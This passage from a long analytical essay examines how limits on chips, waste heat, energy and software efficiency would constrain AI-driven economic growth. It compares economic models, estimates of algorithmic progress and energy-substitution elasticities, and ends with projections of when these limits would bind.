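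The maximum comes from Ho and colleagues' limit for CMOS chips, multiplied by the electricity a dollar would buy at one cent per kilowatt-hour and spread over ten years. It is generous because it counts only electricity, which is less than 5% of the cost of cloud computing today, so chips would have to become almost free to reach it. It also starts from the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic but ends with a limit for 4-bit arithmetic, which is 16 times higher than the 16-bit limit under Ho and colleagues' rule.

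The second ceiling is on heat. However many chips the economy buys, the computing it can actually use levels off:

usable computing = Q / (1 + Q/C)

C is 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year, which is what CMOS chips at their limit could do with 1% of the sunlight reaching the Earth. This is about 600 million times the computing the world's AI chips could do in 2025. When Q equals C, only half of Q is usable. One per cent of sunlight is about 1,740 terawatts. If all of it were extra heat, it would warm the Earth nearly as much as doubling carbon dioxide, which is equivalent to 2,000 terawatts. C therefore seems about right as a rough limit for a planet people still want to live on.

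In *GATE*, the cost of expansion also rises faster than the square of the rate at which the economy adds chips, partly because a chip factory takes around two years to build. About 30% of the chip stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year. The model doesn't include power stations or grid connections, though Epoch AI names electricity supply as something to add later. It can include a fixed natural resource such as land, but by default this has no effect.

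In Epoch AI's model, technology outside AI never improves, so computers do no general research. Epoch AI says this omission may make its growth estimates too low. Including such improvements could have made growth accelerate without limit, and the model would then have needed more constraints on energy, heat and raw materials to remain usable.

The model treats all computing as interchangeable, so it leaves out another physical limit, the time it takes to move data between chips. Epoch AI cites work showing that this delay could severely restrict single training runs larger than about 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. An economy could therefore have plenty of computing in total and still be unable to use it all to train one AI model.

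Here is how the models compare:

| Model | How computing grows | Limit on chips | Limit on energy or heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrepo | At an assumed rate, without bound | None | None |
| Hanson | The economy buys it at a price that keeps falling | None | None |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | The economy buys digital workers at a constant price | None in the equations | None in the equations |
| Aghion and colleagues | Part of capital in general, which the economy buys | None | None |
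| *GATE* | The economy buys it and pays for research to improve it | 10^23 FLOP a year per dollar | Heat only, at 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year |

### How much output would the heat limit allow?

Putting *GATE*'s heat limit into Restrepo's formula gives a rough estimate of how large the economy could get. The limit is 6 × 10^30 FLOP/s, or 800 to 80,000 times the combined computing of 8 billion human brains. If software were as efficient as the brain, computers would contribute 800 to 80,000 times as much to output as people. Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, provided computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Under both assumptions, output at the limit would be at least 800 times today's total wages, even with no further improvement in technology.

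A low enough limit would permanently leave some physical jobs to people, but *GATE*'s limit seems too high for that, judging by the numbers in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*. If physical work accounts for half of production and only people can do it, 20% growth in computing gives 10% growth in output, plus any growth from having more or better-equipped workers.

In the paper's example, replacing an hour of physical work takes 10^21 FLOP, computing grows 22% a year, and physical work becomes automatable after 92 years. But the example starts with 10^22 FLOP a year, while the paper's own estimate for 2025 is 10^22 FLOP per second, or 3 × 10^29 a year. The example also includes only about 500,000 full-time workers, while the world has 3.6 billion. Correcting both numbers shortens the wait to about 50 years. Replacing all 3.6 billion workers would take 7 × 10^33 FLOP a year, and the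 heat limit is nearly 30,000 times higher. Physical limits would therefore protect these jobs only if physical work were far harder to automate than the paper assumes, or if the limit on computing were far lower.

### Will computing keep growing?

Thompson and colleagues object that Restrepo assumes the most important thing, that computing will keep growing. His model doesn't explain where the computing comes from or who would pay for it, and they urge economists to include both in future models. They give three main reasons to doubt that the growth will continue.

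Progress in chips has slowed. The performance of ordinary microprocessors improved 52% a year from 1994 to 2003, but only 4% a year from 2015 to 2018. Performance per dollar improved 48% a year from 1994 to 2004 and 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. These figures are old and describe general-purpose processors. AI chips have kept getting about 40% more energy-efficient each year, and Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that progress in such chips has lasted longer. But they expect these chips to reach the same limits eventually, since chip components are approaching the size of atoms. Better software could make up for some of the slowdown, though they think it has limits too. Without progress in chips or software, more computing would cost proportionally more money.

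That wouldn't necessarily stop growth. Erdil and Besiroglu make the same assumption in their model of digital workers, and the economy in it can still grow 30% a year. Slower chip progress would stop growth only if digital workers were also expensive or something else were scarce.

Thompson and colleagues' second objection is that doubling people and computing would not double output, as Restrepo assumes, if production also needs materials such as rare earth minerals that neither can supply. Restrepo accepts that other scarce inputs would weaken his conclusion about wages, but expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy. This is plausible for energy up to the heat limit, but much less plausible beyond it. Thompson and colleagues add that people want different things as they get richer, such as more health care and education, so doubling production of everything might not double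 its value to them.

Their third reason is economic, not physical. Companies buy computing only if it is cheaper than hiring people. If the cost of automating a task falls slowly, they may stop adding computing long before they run out of energy, and the amount of computing in the economy could level off. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of computer-vision tasks which found that employing people would still make economic sense for decades, even if automation got 50% cheaper every year. I doubt this applies to much of the economy, since 20 years of halving makes something a million times cheaper. Still, if computing did level off for this reason, growth would slow as it does in the capped version of Restrepo's model, with most of the available energy unused.

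## Can better software make up for a limit on computing?

Better software can make up for a limit on computing for a time, because it gets more useful work out of the same chips with no extra energy. One recent estimate is that it cuts the computing needed to train an AI model of a given ability about sixfold a year. Software might still improve a billionfold before it reached its own limits, although that number is little better than a guess. At sixfold a year, that would take less than 12 years. Software research also needs computing for experiments, so a cap on computing could slow progress well before then.

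### Measuring software progress

The usual measure of software progress is the reduction in computing needed to reach the same result. If a model needs 10^24 FLOP of training to match one that took 6 × 10^24 a year earlier, software has improved sixfold, and the same chips use a sixth of the energy. A developer can then train an equally good model for less money, or use the original amount of computing to train a better one. Chips become about 40% more efficient each year, so they would take more than five years to match one year of sixfold software progress.

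*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) applied this measure to AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network. By 2019, reaching AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less arithmetic than in 2012. At the pace of Moore's law, chips would have improved by a factor of 11 over the same years.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. It found that the computing language models needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. The true halving time could be anywhere from 5 to 14 months. Growth in computing contributed even more than software to better performance over that period.

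Long-run comparisons are difficult because AI models soon score close to 100% on most tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by placing 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with more computing, and b is the quality of the software. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within each generation of Meta's Llama models, which share a training recipe, so their differences should come from computing alone. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The computing needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

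Because k is in the exponent, small errors in it have large effects. Llama 2 gives a fourfold gain per year and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold gain. The full range of uncertainty runs from no gain to a fiftyfold gain.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has much better data on his company's models than outsiders do. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. That fits the sixfold annual estimate for software improvement better than the older 2.8-fold one. According to Our World in Data, the computing used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. On a logarithmic scale, software improving sixfold a year would account for 55% of the combined growth, and software improving 2.8-fold would account for 41%. *My picture of the present in AI* puts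 the share of algorithmic progress at perhaps 60% to 80%.

The sixfold figure also leaves out much of post-training, the later stage in which models learn, for example, to reason through a problem before answering. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* tries to include it and gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

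### How much of the gain is really better algorithms?

Published estimates of software progress in the main stage of training range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. As Epoch AI explains, companies often don't disclose how much computing they used, and some tune their models to do well on tests. Statistical models may also assume that every company has equally good software at a given time, which is untrue.

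A more serious problem for predicting the effects of a cap on computing is that better algorithms may save much less computing at small scale than earlier estimates imply. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and undid its improvements one by one to measure each one's contribution. Together, the improvements made it 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older design that transformers replaced, whereas multiplying their separate effects would have predicted 21.7 times. Even after adding other innovations from the literature, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, while the 2024 estimate implied a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

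Most of the missing gain seems to appear only in large training runs. In experiments, a transformer was about 6 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. In an extrapolation to the much larger runs of 2023, the switch to transformers and "Chinchilla" scaling, which gives a model more training data for its size, together made up 88% of the gain that could be accounted for, measured on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation is long, from experiments below 10^18 FLOP to runs of about 10^23. Epoch AI calculates that it implies a gain of about 2.2-fold a year.

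So some of the apparently steady progress from new ideas may come from a few old ideas that become more useful as training runs grow. That part of the progress would stop if training runs stopped growing.

Better training data may matter more than better algorithms. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested combinations of model designs and public data from different years between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and newer designs 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. The test was small-scale and used public data, so it probably understates what the leading companies achieved.

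Some data also takes computing to make. In distillation, for example, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with 3% of the training compute, but BERT had to be trained first.

All these estimates concern training, while an economy's output depends more on how much computing it takes to run the trained models (the α in Restrepo's model). The IEA finds that the energy used per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, which suggests that the computing needed per task is falling quickly too, though better chips account for some of the drop in energy.

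### How much room is left?

Forethought estimates that software could still improve by about 12 orders of magnitude. It starts with the computing a human brain does in a lifetime of learning, which it estimates at 10^24 FLOP. It then extends the trend from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and assumes that training GPT-6 would take 10^29 FLOP. If each of the model's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, the brain would be 10^5 times as efficient a learner. AI software could therefore improve by at least five orders of magnitude.

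Forethought adds another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude because the brain is unlikely to be the best possible learner. People spend little of their lives in focused study, and the material they learn from could be much better. The brain's design also evolved through blind search and had to fit into a body. Adding this range to the first five orders of magnitude gives a total of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

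OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which has the largest training run in the database that Our World in Data uses. The estimate for it is 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, about 100 times less than Forethought assumed. Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26. That leaves much less of a gap between AI and the brain:

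| Model used for comparison | Training compute (FLOP) | Gap to the brain (orders of magnitude) | Total room (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6, as Forethought assumed | 10^29 | 5 | 9–15 |
| GPT-6 Astra, as estimated | 9.4 × 10^26 | 3 | 7–13 |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Under 10^26 | Under 2 | Under 6–12 |

The midpoint falls from 12 to about 10 for GPT-6 Astra and to less than 9 for most of the Claude models. Some of this drop is probably due to progress made since Forethought published its estimate in March 2025.

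Kaplan's figure covers only "most" models. In the comments on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's strongest models, such as Fable, could have used more computing than that. If today's models still learn less from their training than a person does in a lifetime, today's software would need more computing to match a person than those models used, which would widen the gap again.

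The figure for the brain is even less certain. A total of 10^24 FLOP corresponds to 10^15 FLOP/s for about 30 years. Restrepo's range for the brain is 10^16 to 10^18 FLOP/s, which would put a lifetime's learning at 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP. At the top of that range, the Claude models would already have used less computing than a person uses to learn, and the first part of Forethought's estimate would disappear.

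Most of the remaining room for software to improve therefore comes from learning better than the brain, which could add 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, though nobody has measured this. I think nine orders of magnitude is a reasonable guess for the remaining room, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand in either direction. Software would cover that distance in about 12 years if it improved sixfold a year, or about 26 years at the 2.2-fold rate.

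### Why software has limits too

A computer with S bits of memory can hold at most 2^S different programs. For any task and time limit, one of those programs must do at least as well as all the others, so no software for that computer can do better. This proves that a limit exists, but it gives no useful idea of where the limit is. Even 125 bytes of memory can hold 2^1000 different programs, or about 10^301.

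Some tasks also have a proven minimum amount of computation. The best example for AI is matrix multiplication, because most of the arithmetic in neural networks is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The ordinary way to multiply two tables with n rows and n columns takes n³ multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2-by-2 tables with seven multiplications instead of eight. A larger table can be treated as a 2-by-2 table of blocks, so the same method can be applied to the blocks, then to the blocks inside them, and so on. This lowers the exponent from 3 to log2(7), or about 2.81.

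Decades of work brought the exponent down to 2.371 by 2024. In October 2026 OpenAI showed that 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable. Soon after, *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gave an independent proof that constructs the method explicitly. In November OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better, which makes the exponent exactly 9/4. It also wrote out the result for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

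Maier (2026) outlines the November proof in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The proof assumes that a faster method exists and uses it to repeatedly shrink a network that checks whether all the words in a list are different. Eventually the network becomes smaller than another theorem allows, so the faster method can't exist.

OpenAI's paper also gives a minimum for tables of any size, though the Lean version doesn't cover it. Multiplying two n-by-n tables takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, no matter how many additions are used. For n = 10,000, the ordinary method takes 10^12 multiplications and the minimum is 5 × 10^8. Better algorithms for this one operation could therefore reduce the multiplications by at most a factor of 2,000. The practical gain would be far smaller, because the methods with the lowest exponents tend to be faster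 only for impossibly large tables. Maier expects no change in practical computing.

This doesn't limit how capable AI can be. The theorem covers exact multiplication of arbitrary tables, and a neural network needs neither exact answers nor arbitrary tables. Designers can round the numbers, set many of them to zero or use only part of the network for each word. Better data can also let a smaller network do the same job with fewer multiplications. A theorem that limited AI directly would have to cover every program that could do a given job, such as designing a working drug.

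For some tasks, neither better software nor more computing can improve the result beyond a certain point. No program can correctly predict a fair coin toss more than half the time, on average. Similarly, Gundlach and colleagues' model of how well networks predict text includes an error that no amount of training removes.

### Does software research need computing?

Researchers find better software largely by trying ideas out, and the trials use computing. Kaplan calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though he credits algorithms with most of the recent gains. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt to describe this:

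pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

If computing for experiments stayed fixed, ten times as many researchers would speed up progress only 3.5-fold, and a hundred times as many about 13-fold. These figures may be too optimistic, because in the formula behind them, extra researchers can make up for missing computing without limit. If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing is below 1, progress could not exceed a maximum pace, however many researchers there were.

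Once AI does the research, both the researchers and their experiments need computing. If total computing is capped, every chip running an AI researcher is one fewer for experiments. The best split under the formula would be 55% for researchers and 45% for experiments.

Better software would still let the same chips run more AI researchers, and they could improve the software further. Whether this feedback speeds up or dies out depends on what Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, calls r:

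r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when research inputs double. If each doubling of efficiency in turn doubles all research inputs, later doublings come faster when r is above 1, even with no new chips, and slower when r is below 1. Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, according to Epoch AI.

If better software adds researchers but doesn't reduce the computing that experiments need, r must be higher for progress to speed up. By Tadepalli's formula, doubling software efficiency would then raise research inputs by only 46%, so r would have to be above 1.8.

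Gains that depend on scale also lower r, because past estimates come from years when training runs were growing. Davidson thinks the effect is small and illustrates it with invented numbers. A company trains one model with 10^25 FLOP and a year later trains a better one with 3 × 10^25. The old software would have needed 10^26 to match the new model, so the measured gain is 3.3-fold. If the company had tested the new software at the old scale, the gain might have been 2.5-fold. That would lower r by about a quarter, which matters only if r is already close to the threshold. The correction is small because it covers one year of growth in computing, whereas Gundlach and colleagues compare today's software with a design from before 2017.

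Evidence from inside an AI company is hard to interpret. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup, and tentatively attributes 80% of it to help from AI. But the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on the analysis, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Tadepalli also argues that a company whose researchers had become more productive would buy more computing for their experiments. Allowing for that brings AI's share of the speedup below half.

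How much a cap would slow software research depends on when computing reaches it. If a shortage of chips or power stopped computing growth in the next few years, researchers would have to ration experiments almost immediately. The heat limit in *GATE* is much higher, and an economy at that limit could do enough computing every second for 60,000 training runs of 10^26 FLOP each. Experiments on the scale of today's largest models would then use a tiny share of the available computing, but researchers would probably have already found most of the improvements that such experiments can reveal.

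## Can output keep growing when energy use cannot?

Output can keep growing after energy use stops growing, but how far depends mostly on how easily other inputs can replace energy. Output could only about double if replacing energy stays as hard as it is over a year or two, but it would have no ceiling if replacement became somewhat easier than long-run estimates suggest.

### How fast energy per dollar has fallen

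Worldwide, energy intensity (energy used per unit of output) has fallen about 1.1% a year, according to Murphy's fit to several decades of data. Output grew about 3% a year, so energy use still rose about 2% a year. Economists call this relative decoupling, as opposed to absolute decoupling, in which output grows while energy use stays flat or falls.

Some rich countries appear to have managed that. The United States used about as much energy in 2023 as in 2000, while its output grew roughly 60%, so its energy intensity fell about 2% a year. But a country can improve its own figure by closing steelworks and importing the steel. Murphy cites research on Switzerland which found that much of the country's decoupling came from moving industry abroad. The world as a whole has no imports, so 1.1% is the safer number. (Murphy also suspects that debt makes some growth illusory. This is a weaker point,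 since output counts what people actually produce, however the buyers paid for it.)

The decline can't all come from better machines for long. In Do the Math's *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011), Murphy notes that about two-thirds of US energy goes through engines and power stations that burn fuel or use other heat, and that physical limits cap their improvement at a factor of two. Even a tenfold cut in heating energy from ideal heat pumps would reduce total energy use by only 9% if heating takes 10% of the total. He expects about a twofold gain overall, which would take 70 years at 1% a year.

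Computing has far more room for efficiency gains than that, since ordinary transistors could become a few hundred times more efficient. But data centres use less than 0.3% of the world's energy, so these gains matter for overall energy efficiency only if computing comes to dominate energy use.

*Thermodynamics of long-run economic innovation and growth* (2013) gives a much more pessimistic account, in which energy use depends on accumulated wealth, the sum of all past output. By its figures, every thousand dollars of this wealth needs 7.1 watts of continuous power. Taken literally, this means wealth can't grow in a year when energy use is flat, so output that year must be zero. World energy use fell in 2009 and 2020, yet output in both years stayed within a few per cent of the year before.

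### Murphy's argument

Murphy asks what would happen if the economy kept growing after physical activity stopped growing. Suppose physical goods make up half of output at that point, and the other half is activities that need few resources, such as counselling, art dealing and gambling. If total output keeps growing 2.3% a year, or tenfold a century, all the growth has to come from the second half. Physical goods' share of the economy falls to 5% after 100 years and 0.5% after 200.

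Food, energy and materials would then cost people almost nothing relative to their incomes. Murphy thinks this is absurd, because nobody can live without these things and their supply can't grow, so one person could buy them all and raise the price. He concludes that their share of the economy must stop shrinking at some point, and that growth will stop when that happens. In his illustration, the share stops shrinking at a quarter, which allows output to double. A floor of 1% would allow output to grow 50-fold, so the limit on growth depends almost entirely on a number he admits is arbitrary.

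History suggests that any single necessity can shrink to a small share of the economy. In 2011 Murphy thought it unworkable for food production to fall to 1% of the economy, because farmers' wages would sink far below everyone else's. Farming already accounts for about 1% of US output, and farmers haven't become destitute, because very few people now grow the food. But farms achieved this partly by using more energy, so it doesn't refute Murphy's argument. He also concedes that the end of economic growth follows less directly from physics than the end of physical growth.

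### Growth in quality

The economist Noah Smith, on his blog Noahpinion, replies that air is essential, fixed in supply and free, yet nobody tries to corner the market in it. The comparison is poor because there is more air than anyone wants, whereas energy at a physical limit would be scarce. He argues more convincingly that a buyer who tried to corner a market would drive up the price he had to pay and probably lose money.

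Smith's better point is that economists count improvements in quality as growth, so a drug that cures people in a day instead of a week adds to output even if it takes no more energy to make. According to Smith, Murphy grants in Do the Math's *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist* that life could keep getting better on a fixed energy supply, but prefers to call this "development". If so, part of their dispute is only about what to call it. Smith expects even this kind of growth to end eventually, because people will learn to change their own desires until they want nothing more.

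Virtual reality is the usual example of output that improves in quality without growing in quantity. Murphy objects that some people would refuse to live in it. Smith answers that a hundred holdouts with stagnant incomes wouldn't stop the average from rising. A more serious difficulty is that virtual worlds run on computers, which use energy. The economist Bryan Caplan, in Econlib (2009), doubts that computing would be too scarce, since nobody needs a simulation to be accurate down to the microscopic level. Leaving out that detail saves a great deal of computing, but only once. After that, an economy at its energy limit could improve its virtual worlds only through more efficient chips, better software or better choices about what to simulate.

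### How much value fits in an atom?

In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky supposes that the world economy grows 2% a year for another 8,200 years. It would then be 3 × 10^70 times its present size. The galaxy has fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's.

Robin Hanson had made the same argument with faster growth in *Limits to growth* (2009). The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes a passage in which he assumes that output doubles every 15 years, which multiplies it by 10^200 in ten thousand years. Each atom in the galaxy would then have to support the equivalent of 10^140 people at today's standard of living.

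In Econlib, Caplan answers by imagining a universe with one person and one excellent virtual reality machine, in which whatever the person thinks of happens. He asks why we shouldn't say that this person's standard of living is infinitely higher than ours. One reason is that getting everything you want needn't be worth an infinite amount. If each further wish were worth half as much as the one before, all of them together would be worth only twice the first.

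Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, give another reason. Minds are physical, so they can tell only a finite number of outcomes apart, and value must also be finite. This bound is almost uselessly high, since by their estimate the galaxy could store a number with 3 × 10^133 digits. Their economic examples are more informative. If people instantly turned the whole mass of the galaxy into more people, each producing 10^100 dollars a year, the average return over 100,000 years would still be only 0.3% a year on everything humanity could invest today.

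Karnofsky takes up the objection about quality in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. A single experience could in principle be worth 10^71 times the world's yearly output. But then, he says, a person who didn't mind risk should accept almost certain death for a 1 in 10^71 chance of having it. He also imagines every atom in the galaxy as a person whose every second is worth as much as today's whole economy produces in a year. Growth of 2% would reach that point in 9,150 years. (He counts ten times too many seconds in a year, but correcting this brings the date forward by only about 120 years.)

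The gamble is less convincing than the arithmetic because output statistics compare neighbouring years. An economy could beat the previous year by 2% thousands of times in a row without ever producing anything worth dying for. Karnofsky avoids this problem by assuming that 2% growth means 2% more of whatever is really valuable, and he says he isn't offering a proof. Either way, the argument has little bearing on this century, because even at 30% a year the economy would take about 620 years to grow 3 × 10^70-fold.

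### How much depends on substitution

A simple production function turns the dispute between Murphy and the economists into a question about one number. Let output depend on energy and on everything else, with each measured relative to today:

output = [0.05 × energy^ρ + 0.95 × other inputs^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The 0.05 is energy's weight, roughly its share of spending. The symbol σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily other inputs replace energy. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

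output = 1 / (0.05/energy + 0.95/other inputs)

Now hold energy at today's level and let the other inputs grow without limit. The second term shrinks to nothing, and output approaches 1/0.05, or 20 times today's. For any σ below 1, the ceiling is 20^(σ/(1 − σ)). The last two columns of the table show what happens when other inputs have grown tenfold:

| Elasticity (σ) | Highest possible output | Output with ten times the other inputs | Energy's share of spending by then |
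|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 99.8% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 6.9 | 34% |
| 0.6 | 89 | 7.8 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 160,000 | 8.6 | 9% |
| 1 | No ceiling | 8.9 | 5% |
| 2 | No ceiling | 9.3 | 1.6% |

Energy's share of spending vanishes, as Murphy describes, only when σ is above 1. When σ is below 1, energy becomes so expensive that it takes up a growing share of spending, and this ends growth. When σ is exactly 1, energy's share stays at 5% while output grows without limit. Growth on a fixed energy supply therefore doesn't require energy to become nearly free, as Murphy assumes it does. His conclusion could still be right, but the reason would be that energy became too expensive.

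Estimates based on how energy use responds to prices typically put σ at around 0.2 over the first year or so and around 0.6 in the long run. When fuel prices jump, people can drive a little less right away, but it takes years to replace cars, boilers and factories. At the long-run figure, output could grow 89-fold on today's energy.

That number is very uncertain. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity between capital and labour in the United States. If energy had the same range, the ceiling could be anywhere from 12 times today's output to 500 million times. Elasticity estimates also all come from price changes of perhaps a factor of two or three, so they can't show how an economy would behave if other inputs grew a thousandfold and energy didn't grow at all.

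The ceiling rises in proportion to the energy supply and to the efficiency with which the economy uses it. With σ at 0.5, a hundredfold increase in energy use, roughly what the Earth's heat limit allows, would raise the ceiling from 20 times today's output to 2,000 times. Adding Murphy's twofold gain in efficiency would raise it to 4,000 times.

Output can also grow quickly before reaching a low ceiling. With σ at 0.5, energy use fixed and other inputs growing 30% a year, output would still rise tenfold in 11 years.

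### When efficiency raises energy use

Greater efficiency makes things cheaper, so people use more of them, which is called the rebound effect. Suppose a process becomes twice as energy-efficient and its product costs half as much. Energy use then falls by a quarter if people buy 1.5 times as much, but rises by half if they buy three times as much.

Refrigerators are at one end of the range. According to Do the Math, refrigerators in 2011 used half as much energy as those made 35 years earlier, and hardly anyone wants a second one just because it would be cheap to run. Computing is closer to the other end, because people keep finding new uses for it. Between 2010 and 2018, data centres did 6.5 times as much computing with about 6% more energy, so extra use cancelled out nearly all the savings. More recently, energy per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data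 centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. If the tasks were comparable, people must have run at least 15 times as many.

Neither case proves that efficiency caused the extra use. People would have watched more video in the 2010s anyway, and AI models also became much more useful. Electricity is just under 5% of the cost of cloud computing, so a chip that used half the energy but was otherwise identical would make computing only about 2.5% cheaper. Even if demand rose 5% in response, energy use would fall by nearly half. A large rebound requires the total cost of computing to fall, as happens when better chips or software also do more work per dollar.

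A company whose data centre has a fixed grid connection and more customers than it can serve will use any power it saves to run more chips. Murphy cites work which found that greater use offsets efficiency gains in the wider economy too, and that absolute decoupling appears to be impossible. These findings suggest that efficiency won't reduce energy use, but they hardly matter for an economy already at its energy limit, because total use can't rise and every joule saved goes into more output.

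### A maximum output from waste heat

Hein and Rudelle (2020), in *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth*, convert the Earth's heat limit into a limit on world output. They assume that the economy stops growing once the planet is 7 degrees warmer than before industry. Greenhouse gases use up 2 of those degrees if climate policy succeeds and 5 if it goes badly. The rest is available for waste heat, which they calculate as

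warming from waste heat = 114 degrees × (heat people release / sunlight reaching the Earth)

To this they add solar, wind and other renewable energy, which they treat as producing no extra heat. Competition for land limits it to between 200,000 and 1 million TWh a year, compared with the 162,000 TWh of energy the world produced in 2017. Finally, they turn energy into output with a formula fitted to world data from 1960 to 2015:

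output = 0.928 × energy^1.48, with both relative to 2017

The results, as multiples of world output in 2017, are:

| Energy sources | Poor climate policy | Strong climate policy |
|---|---|---|
| Today's kinds of renewable energy only | 1.3 | 14 |
| Fusion or solar power from space as well | 1,784 | 7,003 |

The figure of 1.3 is so low because it is based on the assumption that the world gives up fossil fuels and has little to replace them with. At 2% growth a year, output would reach the limit of 14 in 2151 and the limit of 7,003 in 2464.

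Most of the highest figure comes from the exponent relating output to energy use. With strong climate policy and fusion, people could use about 410 times as much energy as in 2017. If output rose only in proportion to energy use, it could also grow at most about 410-fold. With an exponent of 1.48, output rises 2.8-fold each time energy use doubles, which multiplies that limit by 17.

The formula fits the past very closely, but so would many others, because energy use and output both rose in nearly every year. Technology also improved throughout, so the data can't separate its effect from that of using more energy. The data cover only about a fourfold increase in energy use. The formula also assumes that output can't grow on a fixed energy supply, so its fit isn't evidence that such growth is impossible. Hein and Rudelle acknowledge this and see no fundamental reason why output couldn't decouple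 from energy completely, but they find little sign of it in the world's record so far.

Correcting two of their other assumptions would move the limits in opposite directions. Their warming formula leaves out most climate feedbacks. If those feedbacks made waste heat about two and a half times as damaging, the limit of 7,003 would fall to roughly 1,900. Their figure for renewable energy is cautious. Solar panels on a tenth of the world's land could supply about six times their upper estimate, which would raise the limit of 14 to about 200.

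Blocking 2% of sunlight with mirrors in space would roughly triple the limit of 1,784, but at 2% growth the economy would use up that gain in less than 60 years. Moving production off the planet would help for longer. When people on Earth pay for satellite services, the output counts as part of Earth's economy, but the heat stays in space. The same would be true of AI that ran in orbit and sent down only its answers.

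### Energy and land as bottlenecks

Erdil and Besiroglu reach their estimate of hundredfold headroom much more simply, by comparing the world's energy use with the sunlight reaching the Earth. They put the sunlight at 44,000 terawatts and energy use at 40, which leaves room for about a thousandfold increase. The usual figures are 174,000 and 20 terawatts, so the true ratio is nearly 9,000, though heat would limit nuclear energy much sooner.

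Land is scarcer by their count. Towns and cities cover 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so built-up land could expand 67-fold at most, and only by replacing every farm and forest. If output needed land in fixed proportion, growth of 30% a year would use all the habitable land in 16 years. Output can grow faster than land use, however, because people can build taller, and an economy of data centres and automated factories might need less land per dollar than one of houses and shops.

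Erdil and Besiroglu also estimate the risk of an unforeseen bottleneck. Economic growth has sped up about 30-fold since the first farming societies, and they count one new bottleneck in that time, the rate at which populations can grow. A standard rule for estimating the chance of rare events, applied to this record, gives a 40% chance of another bottleneck before growth speeds up tenfold again. One past case is weak evidence, and they settle on a much lower probability. They think factories and machines could probably be built fast enough, since China has sustained growth of about 10% a year and peaked at 15%, half the rate that explosive growth requires.

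## When would the limits bind?

The world's AI computing grew about 2.6-fold in the past year. At that pace it would reach the limit for ordinary chips on a habitable Earth in about 18 years, around 2044. If it grew 30% a year instead, reaching that limit would take about 64 years. Money, copper and electricity would run short sooner, so growth will probably slow before it reaches any limit set by physics.

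### Adding up the headroom

Computing capacity is power multiplied by efficiency, so the orders of magnitude left in each add up. In 2025 Forethought estimated that better chips could add about 2 orders of magnitude with CMOS, or 6 near the Landauer limit. Building more chips could add 5 if they ran on solar power on Earth, and another 9 if they used the Sun's whole output. The total is about 7 orders of magnitude for CMOS chips on Earth, 11 for chips near the Landauer limit on Earth, and 20 if those chips used all the Sun's energy.

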